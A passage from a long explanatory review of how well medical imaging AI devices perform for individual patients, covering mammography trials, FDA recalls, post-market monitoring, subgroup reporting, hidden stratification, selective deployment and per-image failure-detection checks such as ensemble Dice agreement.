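PRAIM and MASAI measured the results of radiologists working with AI, under particular rules about who reads which mammograms. They do not report how reliable the software's output was for a given woman, and a change that improves a programme's overall results can still harm some of the women in it. In MASAI, a woman with a score of 4 had one human reader instead of two. If she had a cancer that the software underrated and the single reader overlooked, a second reader might have found it. The trial's averages include any such cases but cannot show how many there were, because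 no woman was screened both ways. Eleven fewer interval cancers could mean that using AI prevented 11 and added none, or that it prevented 40 and added 29.

Kelly and colleagues had human readings and software outputs for the same stored mammograms, so they could count gains and losses separately. They simulated a programme in which the software replaced the second reader. The simulated programme found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed and missed 40 that they had found, a net gain of 191. Most of the cancers in both groups were of the more dangerous kinds. The 40 women whose cancers the programme missed would have been better off with two human readers, but no one could have identified them beforehand from the overall result.

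In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 women whose examinations the software had tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the detection rate would have increased by 16.7% instead of 17.6%. The programme's results would hardly have changed, but those 20 women would have received a normal result.

The true number of cancers among examinations tagged "normal" may be higher, because the count includes only those that a radiologist found. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged examinations, nearly twice the rate in the group read with the software. They may have looked harder without the software, but the way they chose examinations, or chance, could also explain the difference. Follow-up for interval cancers would help to settle this, but Eisemann and colleagues did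 not yet have it.

### Product recalls and studies of outcomes

When a manufacturer finds a fault in a device already on sale, it may issue a recall, which means correcting the device or withdrawing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records up to November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance.

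Among the recalled devices, those without reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on stored data and 2.0 for those with a prospective study. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation.

This does not show that a validation study would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues took validation status from the FDA's public summaries, so a device with no reported validation may still have been validated. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They may sell to more hospitals, giving users more chances to find faults, or have larger departments that look for faults and report them. Adjusting for manufacturer type accounts for only part of these differences.

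In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Hardware is another possible explanation for this difference, since 12.1% of products that combine software with a physical device had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner can have a faulty cable or an overheating part, which a test of diagnostic accuracy would not reveal.

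When Ren and colleagues modelled many characteristics together, the difference shrank. They estimated that a typical radiology product combining software and hardware, with no earlier safety reports, had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty around each figure is several times larger than the difference between them. Better validation may well prevent some recalls, but these data are not enough to establish how many.

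Recall records also contain only faults that somebody noticed. If a device misses most cancers on one rare kind of image, each radiologist may see a single unexplained miss every few years and report nothing. A device with no recalls could still be unreliable for some patients.

Few studies have followed patients long enough to show whether they fared better. Lunde (2026) reviewed 1,357 devices and found evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only 3. Just 12 devices had posted trial results, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients, and they often excluded vulnerable people. A hospital that wants to know how a device performs on its own patients will usually have to measure it.

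### What monitoring can detect

On 30 September 2025, following an advisory committee meeting in November 2024, the FDA requested comment on how hospitals and manufacturers should measure the performance of AI devices in the real world. Newberger's *Request for Comments* (2025) explains that the FDA sought practical ways to identify performance drift, including changes in a device's inputs and outputs, and set a deadline of 1 December 2025. In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists among the topics the data to use after a device goes on sale and the results that should trigger a response. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* was for discussion only, was neither draft nor final guidance, and imposed no new duty to monitor.

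A hospital can detect changed inputs almost at once if it records the scanner model, software version and settings for every image. With those records, the London services would have known about the newer Hologic machines before the first woman arrived. But not every update affects the images, so the hospital still has to check whether the device's results have changed.

Monitoring the outputs takes days or weeks. If a device suddenly flags twice as many patients, the threshold may be wrong or more patients may be ill, and the count does not show which. Raising the threshold is the right response in the first case but would miss disease in the second. Kelly and colleagues saw large differences from week to week in who came for screening, which makes a gradual change hard to spot. Opposite changes in two groups of patients can also cancel out in the overall rate.

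To monitor a device's sensitivity, a hospital needs to know which patients were ill, and that can take years. A biopsy may show within weeks that an alarm was false, but a missed cancer may not come to light until the next screening visit, which is three years later in the UK. A screening service also needs about 85 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% with a standard statistical test. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening about 10,600 women, more than the two London services included in the whole silent study.

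A failure that affects few patients takes far longer to detect. Suppose sensitivity falls from 90% to 30%, but only for one kind of image that accounts for 5% of cancers. Overall sensitivity then falls by three points, to 87%, and the service would need about 840 cancers, among about 105,000 women, to have the same chance of noticing. If it tracked that kind of image separately, it would need only ten such cancers, which it could expect among about 25,000 women. But it would first have to suspect a problem with those images.

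When monitoring reveals a fault, the hospital can correct the device for future patients and run the corrected version on stored images from earlier ones. If the correction changes the result for a woman whose cancer the device had missed, the hospital could recall her. Until then, the hospital counts her "no finding" as a correct result unless somebody diagnoses the cancer in another way.

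## Subgroup studies and the limits of a demographic summary

The doctor treating the woman with the cough cannot wait years for a monitoring programme to reveal a weakness in the device, but she can look up today which patients' data the manufacturer used to train or validate it. A demographic summary gives those patients' age, sex, and race or ethnicity. Subgroup results are more informative because they give the device's accuracy for each group separately.

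For most devices, a clinician will find no separate result for women or for people of her patient's age. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, about three quarters of them in radiology. The records reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that the manufacturer had done no such study for another 24.1%, and gave no information for the rest.

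Of the 505 devices with a study, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% had information on age subgroups, or about 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. Even basic measures were often missing. Sensitivity was available for only 183 of the 505, though it does not apply to devices that make no diagnosis, such as software that removes noise from images. Windecker and colleagues used only documents on the FDA's website, and the manual that comes with a device may contain more.

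Older records contained even less and rarely described the equipment. Allegretto, in *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, reports on a study of 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2021. Patient demographics were disclosed for only 4% of the algorithms (about six), and machine specifications for 5.3% (about eight).

### What the FDA asks manufacturers to disclose

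The FDA's general advice on labelling AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was issued on 7 January and is still a draft. It recommends that the labelling describe the data used for development, including the sources, study sites, number of patients and "demographic distributions". It also recommends that manufacturers report accuracy in important subgroups, including those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, geographic site and the equipment that collected the data. The draft also advises them to list known limitations, such as a training set with few examples of a rare form of the disease. Manufacturers can present the information in a model card, a short standard summary, but the draft does not require one.

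The draft guidance does not bind manufacturers, and neither would a final version, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for work the agency does if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the fiscal 2027 plan, published on 1 October 2026, makes finalizing the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months.

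Some classes of imaging software are subject to binding rules. For one class, the federal regulations on the eCFR, the government's online edition, require labelling that describes the patients in the validation study, the compatible scanners and protocols, and the dataset's characteristics, "including demographics". For software that helps diagnose suspected cancers, the eCFR requires warnings about situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality or use in "certain subpopulations". According to a reprint on CustomsMobile, the test data for such software must include enough cases from each important cohort, including some defined by how staff acquired the image, to estimate accuracy for that cohort with a confidence interval. FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* reproduces a rule that requires results for triage products to be summarized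 by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

The FDA's draft guidance asks for more than a demographic summary. If a manufacturer followed it in full, a doctor could look up the device's accuracy for women, for people around 60 and for her hospital's make of X-ray machine.

### Coleman's argument about representation

Coleman considers a demographically representative dataset desirable but objects to the assumption that it makes a device effective for everyone it represents. His reasoning has three steps:

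1. A network learns from the pixels of its training images and has no need to know the patient's age or ethnicity.
2. A training set can include people of every age, sex and ethnic group whose images nevertheless look very similar.
3. A patient from a well-represented group can therefore have an image that differs greatly from the training images, and the device may be less reliable for her.

By the same reasoning, a patient from a group absent from the data may have an ordinary image on which the device works well.

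Coleman also doubts that doctors could use a description of the training data even if they had one. They would have to consult it for each patient, and many already neglect drug labels. Manufacturers regard training data as valuable property and may write the description with competitors in mind. They may also withhold it for fear that critics will shame them over a lack of diversity. Even a simple category can mislead. The FDA points out that a manufacturer and a hospital may both record "sex", but one means sex at birth and the other means self-reported sex.

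Coleman supports the three steps by explaining how neural networks process images, but other researchers' experiments bear on each of them.

### Demographic information in the image

The features a network learns can carry demographic information even if nobody supplies it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The networks did this accurately, although radiologists cannot. The networks still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that a person could hardly recognize them as X-rays, and differences in body size or disease did not explain the result.

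If a diagnosis is more common in one racial group in the training data, features related to race help a device's network predict that diagnosis, just as features of the hospital helped the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied. The device could then make different errors in different groups without receiving a demographic label.

Some of these features come from how the X-ray was taken rather than from the patient's body. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) altered technical properties of images from two large collections, such as the contrast range and the field of view, and the predictions of race changed. In the original collections, patients of different races had been X-rayed under somewhat different conditions, which explained part of what the networks had learned. A difference between racial groups can therefore partly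 reflect differences in how their images were taken.

### Different images of the same people

In the CT experiment in Tianjin, a sharper reconstruction kernel cut the device's sensitivity by more than half on scans of the same people. Their demographic summary was the same at both settings, so a hospital could not have used it to predict the change. Google's mammography software showed no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity or deprivation, but it still needed a new threshold in London.

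Coleman makes a slightly different claim, that a varied group of patients can produce similar images. This is plausible because Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital in most regions of an X-ray. A hospital with patients of every background would still leave such traces on all their images, and the traces would vary little across the images used to train a device there. This does not establish how often such a device would fail, because a network may not use the traces.

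### Hidden stratification

The strongest evidence for the third step comes from patients with the same recorded diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "hidden stratification" for differences in accuracy between kinds of patient that the labels do not distinguish.

Kooi's example of the treatment tube describes a real failure. In a test on a public collection of chest X-rays, a network that detected collapsed lungs had an overall AUC of 0.87, but its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. The network did best on patients whose doctors had already diagnosed and treated the collapsed lung, and worst on the untreated patients who most needed it.

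A second network classified X-rays of arms and hands as normal or abnormal, with an overall AUC of 0.91. The AUC was 0.98 for metal implants, which are easy to see, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Both were labeled "abnormal", so the standard validation result did not show the difference.

A difference in sensitivity between patients with and without a chest drain can look like a difference between men and women. A detector might, in both sexes, have a sensitivity of 95% for collapsed lungs with a drain and 65% for those without. Suppose that at one hospital, 90% of men with a collapsed lung already have a drain when the X-ray is taken, compared with 70% of women. The device's sensitivity there would be 92% in men and 86% in women. A doctor who saw only those two figures would trust a "no finding" result more for a man. But the device would detect 65% of collapsed lungs in men without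 a drain and 95% in women with one.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) investigated unexplained differences in neural networks' accuracy between men and women in widely used chest X-ray collections. They traced the difference for collapsed lungs to chest drains, and a difference for atelectasis to the wires of heart monitors. The networks seem to have learned to use these objects as clues, and the objects were not equally common in the two sexes. Adding more women to the training data would not necessarily have fixed this, because the added women might have had drains as often as the women already in it.

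Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery, a family of methods that search for groups of images with many errors. A typical method works as follows:

1. A network converts every validation image into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that summarize its features.
2. An algorithm groups images that have similar summaries and similar errors.
3. A person looks at the groups with the most errors and tries to identify what their images have in common.
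4. The investigators check the explanation on new images. This step is necessary because an algorithm that searches for errors will always find some group that did badly by chance.

Methods that search for groups of cases on which a model makes more errors miss many of those groups. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested one such method, Domino, on 1,235 known error-prone groups from photographs, medical images and other data. It correctly identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A manufacturer that runs such a search and finds nothing has therefore not shown that its device is equally accurate on every kind of image.

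### Groups missing from the training data

Coleman's reasoning also implies that a device can work well for people missing from its data. For example, Wu and colleagues tested a mammography network in China, and it ranked patients there as well as it ranked patients in the United States, although its training data included no Chinese images.

Leaving a group out of the training data often makes a model less accurate for that group. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays with different proportions of men and women. Networks trained only on men were less accurate for women across a range of diseases, and networks trained only on women were less accurate for men. With equal numbers of each, the networks did well on both. Because the researchers controlled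 the proportions, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of two hospitals would be.

The demographic makeup of a device's training data is useful evidence about its average performance for a group. If the data included no women, the doctor should trust the device less for the woman with the cough. Training data in which half the patients were women would remove that concern, but the doctor still would not know whether this woman's image resembles theirs.

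### Group results at another hospital

A subgroup result that is accurate at one hospital may be wrong at another. Among patients with a collapsed lung at a second hospital, 70% of men and 90% of women might have a drain by the time of the X-ray. The imaginary detector would then have a sensitivity of 86% in men and 92% in women, whereas at the first hospital it was more sensitive in men.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested how well equal accuracy across demographic groups transfers to new settings. They trained thousands of chest X-ray networks, many with methods designed to make error rates more equal, and measured the fairness gap, which is the difference in error rates between groups. For example, they compared how often a network missed a disease in each group.

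These methods worked on new patients from the same source as the training data. But the networks with the smallest gaps on those patients often did not have the smallest gaps on X-rays from other hospitals. For some combinations of disease and demographic group, networks with smaller gaps on the original source even tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Networks whose internal features contained less demographic information tended to have smaller gaps at new hospitals, so a developer could use that as a criterion for choosing among them. This is a tendency across many networks, so a hospital cannot use it to calculate the gap for its own device.

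A hospital that wants to know whether a device works equally well for all its patients therefore has to measure the device's error rates on them, but it has too few patients to do this reliably.

### Too many groups for the patients available

Dividing a validation set more finely than by sex can leave too few patients in each subgroup to estimate sensitivity. Five age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups, four scanner vendors and three body sizes make 600 combinations (5 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3). A validation set of 3,000 patients has an average of five in each. If 10% of the patients have the disease, each combination has an average of 0.5 patients with the disease from whom to estimate sensitivity.

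The next table shows how the estimate deteriorates for a device with a sensitivity of 90%, if the 300 diseased patients are spread evenly.

| Patients divided by | Groups | Diseased patients per group | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 150 | 85% to 95% |
| Scanner vendor | 4 | 75 | 83% to 97% |
| Age band | 5 | 60 | 82% to 98% |
| Sex and vendor | 8 | 37 or 38 | 80% to 100% |
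| All five features | 600 | 0.5 | No useful estimate |

If the number of diseased patients in each combination varies by chance around an average of 0.5, about 61% of the 600 combinations would contain none. Manufacturers often include extra diseased patients in a validation set, but even if half of the 3,000 had the disease, each combination would have only two or three on average.

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within ten percentage points, investigators need about 35 diseased patients in a group. For 600 groups at a prevalence of 10%, they would need 210,000 patients even if every group were equally common, and some are rare. If an ethnic group makes up 5% of the 3,000 patients, about 15 of its members have the disease. A device that detected 14 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 93%, with a confidence interval of roughly 70% to 99%.

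Even the comparison between the sexes is weak. With 150 diseased patients of each sex, a standard test has only about two chances in three of detecting a real difference in sensitivity between 90% and 80%. A report that found "no significant difference" may have missed a large one. Testing many groups can also produce disparities that aren't real. The five features, taken one at a time, define 19 groups, so investigators who test each group at the usual 5% level should expect about one apparent disparity by chance alone.

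Results for one feature at a time can also hide a failure in a combination of features. A device might have a sensitivity of 98% in women on one vendor's machines and 82% in women on another's, with the reverse in men. If the four combinations are equally common, the sensitivity is 90% for women, for men and for each vendor. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) called this problem fairness gerrymandering.

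Statisticians can reduce the number of patients needed by assuming that the effects of the features add up. A model for the five features then has 15 numbers to estimate instead of 600, and 300 diseased patients may be enough for a rough answer. But the assumption rules out combinations like the one above, where the vendor has opposite effects in men and women. And none of the five features indicates whether a patient has a chest drain, an old scar or a curved spine.

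### What demographic reporting can expose

Demographic results are still useful. Hospitals already record age and sex for nearly everyone, and a failure that affects a whole group can harm many people. Hospitals relied for decades on the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, without checking for such a failure. When the device gave apparently acceptable readings of 92% to 96%, a blood test found dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients (Sjoding et al., 2020). The cause is probably how dark skin absorbs light. Race is an imperfect substitute for that physical property, but comparing racial groups was enough to expose the problem.

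The best-known example in imaging AI is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues. They trained networks on three public collections totalling about 700,000 chest X-rays and counted how often a network labelled an ill patient as healthy. This happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rates were higher still for some people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. An average over all patients would have hidden this pattern, which affects people who often already have less access to care.

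The cause is disputed. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that differences between groups in the image collections could produce such a result on their own. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and if it made more mistakes in one group, the measured error rates would differ even if the network performed equally well for every group. The original researchers had also used one threshold for everyone, which misses more ill patients in a group whose scores are generally lower.

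Lotter's study supports a partly technical explanation for the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups. Some X-rays came from fixed equipment and others from portable machines, and the mix differed between the groups. When he set a separate threshold for each type of view, without using race, the difference in underdiagnosis became smaller. Comparing acquisition settings thus suggested a way to reduce the harm that the comparison by race had revealed.

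Error rates also differ between demographic groups in commercial devices and newer models. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran an FDA-cleared mammography product on mammograms from 4,855 women without cancer. The odds of a false alarm were about 1.5 times as high for Black women as for white women. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a vision-language model with radiologists on chest X-rays. The model missed disease more often in marginalized groups, especially Black women, and the radiologists did not show disparities as large.

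If a manufacturer publishes no subgroup results, a hospital cannot tell a device that is equally accurate for everyone from one that nobody has checked. Hospitals are in this position with most of the devices in Windecker and colleagues' count. Even rough figures, with the number of diseased patients in each group, would at least reveal large differences and show which groups are too small to judge.

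### Selective deployment

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) address what hospitals can do when a device works less well for one group. Some algorithms are less accurate for groups that were rare in the training data, so using them on everyone can harm members of those groups. But waiting until the algorithms work equally well for everyone would lead to deaths in the groups that could benefit now. Using breast cancer and melanoma as examples, they argue that in such cases hospitals may use the algorithm for the well-represented groups and temporarily exclude the others.

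Vandersluis and Savulescu think exclusion is justified only when including the patients would harm them, not when they would only benefit less. They say hospitals should explain to excluded patients why the algorithm is unreliable for them and offer them additional services. Developers should urgently collect the missing data, with regulation and public money if necessary, to keep the exclusion short. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that excluding groups with a history of unjust treatment is a serious matter, but think these measures address the injustice better than giving everyone an algorithm that harms some of them.

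The argument for excluding a group is persuasive if the device harms nearly everyone in it, but much weaker if the device's effect varies widely within the group. Suppose radiologists detect 80% of cancers in an under-represented group when working alone and 74% with the device. The device does harm on average, so the hospital withholds it from the group. But the 74% could be an average of 92% for the seven in ten patients whose images look typical and 32% for the other three in ten.

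| Policy for the under-represented group | Cancers detected per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Device for everyone | 740 |
| Device for no one | 800 |
| Device for patients with typical images only | 884 |

The figures assume that radiologists alone detect 80% of cancers on both kinds of image. Excluding the whole group is better than including it, but it misses 84 cancers per 1,000 that the hospital could have found by selecting patients according to their images. Patients for whom the device works well lose that benefit because of their ethnicity. Patients with atypical images in the well-represented group are still assessed with a device that is worse for them than a radiologist alone.

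Excluding a group also requires better evidence than most subgroup studies provide. If the difference in performance comes from a threshold that does not suit portable X-rays, as part of it did in Lotter's data, the hospital should change the threshold and keep using the device for everyone. If the validation study included only 15 diseased patients from the group, a lower sensitivity may be due to chance. A gap measured at one hospital may also be absent or reversed at another.

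Coleman's proposal to compare each image with the development data is attractive because selecting patients by image would avoid much of the unfairness. But the hospital in the example could detect the extra 84 cancers only if it could reliably tell typical images from atypical ones before anyone knew which patients had cancer.

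## Tests of checks on the individual image

A hospital that wants to use each patient's image to decide whether the device is suitable for that patient needs software that flags doubtful results before anyone knows the diagnosis. Some checks try to predict whether the device's output for a single image is wrong, which is called failure detection. Others look for out-of-distribution images, which differ by some stated measure from the images used to develop the device. Developers have four main ways to build such a check.

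### Confidence, distance, disagreement and conformal sets

The cheapest check uses numbers that the device has already calculated. A network that chooses between answers produces a raw number z for each, and the softmax function turns these into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

The softmax function converts a network's raw outputs into shares that add up to 1, and the largest share is the network's confidence. If the raw outputs are 4 for "no nodule" and 1 for "nodule", the confidence in "no nodule" is 0.95. In a device with a threshold, the gap between the score and the threshold indicates confidence, so a "no finding" result is most doubtful when the score is just below the threshold.

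The network's scores for the possible answers add up to 1 whatever the image shows. A network that was not trained on a certain kind of image still divides this total among the answers it was trained to give, and it may assign nearly all of it to one of them. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) points out that medical imaging models are often overconfident even when wrong.

A distance check measures how far the patient's image lies from the training images. Comparing pixels would be little use, because moving the patient by a centimetre changes most of them. Developers compare features instead, the numbers that a network's later layers calculate from the image. For the Mahalanobis distance, the steps are:

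1. Run every training image through the network and record its features at one layer.
2. Calculate the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new image with features f, calculate d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).
4. Give a warning if d is above a threshold.

If the features are uncorrelated, the formula measures each deviation in standard deviations, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. An image that is three standard deviations from the mean on one feature, four on another and at the mean on the rest has a distance of 5.

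The Mahalanobis distance treats the training images as one cloud. If half came from portable X-ray machines and half from fixed ones, they might form two clouds, and an image in the empty space between them could lie exactly at the mean, with a distance of zero. A nearest-neighbour check avoids this problem by using the distance from the new image to, for example, the tenth-closest training image, but the developer has to store the features of all the training images.

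For a disagreement check, the developer trains several networks for the same task, with different random starting values or different selections of the data, and compares their outputs. If a device gives a yes/no answer, the check can use the spread of the scores. If it outlines an organ, a task called segmentation, the check can compare the outlines with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (volume in both outlines) / (volume of A + volume of B)

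If two networks each mark 1,000 cubic millimetres as liver and 900 of these overlap, their Dice coefficient is 0.90. The pairwise Dice score for five networks is the average over their ten pairs, and a low score triggers a warning.

Conformal prediction gives a warning when the set of possible answers contains more than one. In the earlier example, with a cutoff of 0.70, the software includes "cancer" at scores of 0.30 or higher and "no cancer" at scores of 0.70 or lower, so it returns both answers for scores from 0.30 to 0.70. For a yes/no device with a single cutoff, this is a confidence check whose threshold comes with a guarantee on average. Because of the impossibility theorem, that guarantee does not extend to a particular image.

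Researchers evaluate these checks with the same measures they use for the devices, but the positive cases are the device's failures instead of diseased patients. A check's sensitivity, for example, is the share of device failures that trigger a warning.

### A liver CT model in clinical use

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six checks on software already in use at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The software outlines the liver on CT scans to help doctors estimate its volume and plan operations. It combines five networks trained on different selections from 2,840 scans. In an earlier evaluation on 248 scans, its outlines had an average Dice coefficient of 0.97 against the reference outlines.

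The researchers took one routine scan from each of 400 patients in their internal database and 100 patients in an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries. Two radiologists and a researcher in interventional radiology rated the software's outline of the liver on each scan from 1 to 5. An outline counted as a failure if at least two of them thought it needed major editing, meaning changes to at least a tenth of the liver's slices. The software failed on 13 internal and 5 external scans.

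Three of the checks used only the network's outputs: plain softmax confidence, the same confidence after temperature scaling (dividing the raw outputs by a constant), and energy, which combines all the raw outputs into one number. The others compared the five networks' outputs voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel), by pairwise Dice, or by a new version called pairwise surface Dice. Surface Dice is the share of points on two outlines' surfaces that lie within 2 mm of the other surface. It falls when the outlines differ at a boundary, even if their volumes overlap almost entirely.

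| Check | Internal failures caught, of 13 | Specificity | AUC | External failures caught, of 5 | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 4 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 2 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Voxel-by-voxel ensemble | 10 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Pairwise Dice | 11 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 5 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
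| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 5 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Confidence was not much better than guessing at detecting failures, while pairwise surface Dice ranked nearly every failure as more suspect than nearly every good outline. At a specificity of 0.88, pairwise surface Dice gave unnecessary warnings on about 46 of the 387 good internal outlines. It also flagged all 13 failures, so about 59 of the 400 scans had a warning, and 22% of those warnings were correct.

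The check gives a doctor more information about a single scan than the overall failure rate of about 3%. Among scans with a warning, 22% of outlines fail. No outline failed among the roughly 341 scans without a warning, so the failure rate for such scans is below about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. Both rates are still group averages, but a scan's group now depends on its image.

The perfect sensitivity is much less certain than it looks. If the check missed 20% of failures, it would still have a 5.5% chance (0.80 to the power of 13) of catching all 13 in the internal data, so those results are compatible with a miss rate of about 20%. Counting all 18 failures lowers this upper limit to about 15%. The paper's confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 does not reflect this uncertainty, because Bennett and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling their own scans, which contained no misses.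 They acknowledge that the number of failures was small. It was also too small to show that surface Dice catches more failures than pairwise Dice (13 versus 11), although surface Dice had a significantly higher overall AUC.

The threshold also transferred to the other sites less well than the ranking did. The share of good outlines given an unnecessary warning rose from 12% to 23%. Of the 100 external scans, 27 had a warning, and only five of those needed one.

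The results also depend on how failure is defined. The researchers had set the thresholds on another 400 patients, using one radiologist's judgement that 13% of the outlines were failures. The same radiologist failed about 40 (10%) of the internal test outlines, compared with 13 by majority vote. By that radiologist's stricter standard, some of the "unnecessary" warnings would have been correct, and some failures may have had no warning.

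The software failed most often when the left lobe of the liver was enlarged and the outline missed part of it. Other failures occurred in patients with several cysts or metastases, a distended stomach, or an earlier procedure to block a vein supplying part of the liver. Demographic summaries do not include these details. The study's patient table gives sex and age and describes the scanners, so a reader could not have predicted from it which 13 outlines would fail.

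The disagreement checks require almost no extra computation here because the software already runs all five networks. The manufacturer of a single-network device would have to train and run several more, and a hospital could not do this itself. An outline is also easier to check than a diagnosis, because radiologists can see that part of a liver is missing but may not learn for years that a device missed a nodule. Five outlines can differ at thousands of points, while five yes/no networks produce only five scores to compare. The study did not test feature distance or conformal sets.

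### Unusual images and wrong outputs

A distance check finds atypical images, many of which cause no error. In the earlier example of 1,000 cancers, 50 are on atypical images. The device misses 67% of these and 7% of the cancers on typical images. A check that flagged only the atypical images, and all of them, would give 50 warnings among the patients with cancer, and the device would have missed the cancer in about 33 of these. The check would give no warning for the other 67 or so missed cancers, which are on typical images. It would therefore catch about a third of the missed cancers, even though the device is nearly ten times as likely to miss a cancer on an atypical image.

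A nodule hidden behind the heart is an extreme case. If the woman's X-ray looks just like a healthy person's, none of the four checks would give a warning, because the image's features are ordinary, the network's confidence is high, and five networks would probably all output "no finding".

The largest comparison for segmentation confirms that finding unusual images and finding errors are different tasks. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) used six datasets of CT and MRI scans, most of which included test images from other scanners or hospitals, or a different mix of tumours. The Mahalanobis distance came first on most datasets at recognizing images from a changed source, but it was not among the best methods for detecting bad outlines. The most consistent method for that task was pairwise Dice, which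 measures the overlap between the outlines produced by five networks.

Zenk and colleagues trained the heart networks on images from one vendor's scanners and tested them on images from that vendor and three others. By a strict definition, every image from the other vendors was out of distribution, yet the networks outlined the heart well in some of them. The kidney scans all came from the same collection as the training images, but the networks still failed on some.

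To measure success, Zenk and colleagues ranked the outlines by confidence, discarded the least confident ones step by step, and calculated the average error of those that remained. On the kidney and COVID-19 datasets, pairwise Dice reduced this error, averaged over all the steps, by more than 0.1 on the Dice scale compared with the confidence of a single network. Part of the gain came from using five networks together, which usually draw better outlines than one. Simple confidence can also be misleading in segmentation because networks tend to give low confidence along the edge of an organ, so a large organ can get a low average just because its edge is long.

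Checking for disagreement between networks also missed some errors, and changing the threshold could not fix this. On one kidney scan, the networks all marked the same tissue outside the kidneys as a mass, so the pairwise Dice score was high and the error would have gone unnoticed. Lockfisch and colleagues found the same problem with diagnostic networks, all 50 of which sometimes gave the same wrong answer. The check worked better on the prostate scans, where some patients had a receiver coil in the rectum that was absent from the training images. The outlines for these patients were often badly wrong, but they also varied between networks, so the check could detect many of the failures.

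In one exception to the poor results for distance, the Mahalanobis distance sometimes ranked first on the COVID-19 scans when Zenk and colleagues judged the outlines by surface instead of volume. A distance check can therefore work where errors are more likely on images that look unfamiliar, but a developer has to test whether this is true for the device in question.

### Failure detection in diagnosis

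Disagreement checks have succeeded in segmentation, but checks on devices that return a diagnosis have not had clearly comparable success. Bernhardt et al. (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none consistently beat plain softmax confidence. Methods that were better at recognizing unusual images were not necessarily better at recognizing errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2023) found that softmax confidence performed best overall.

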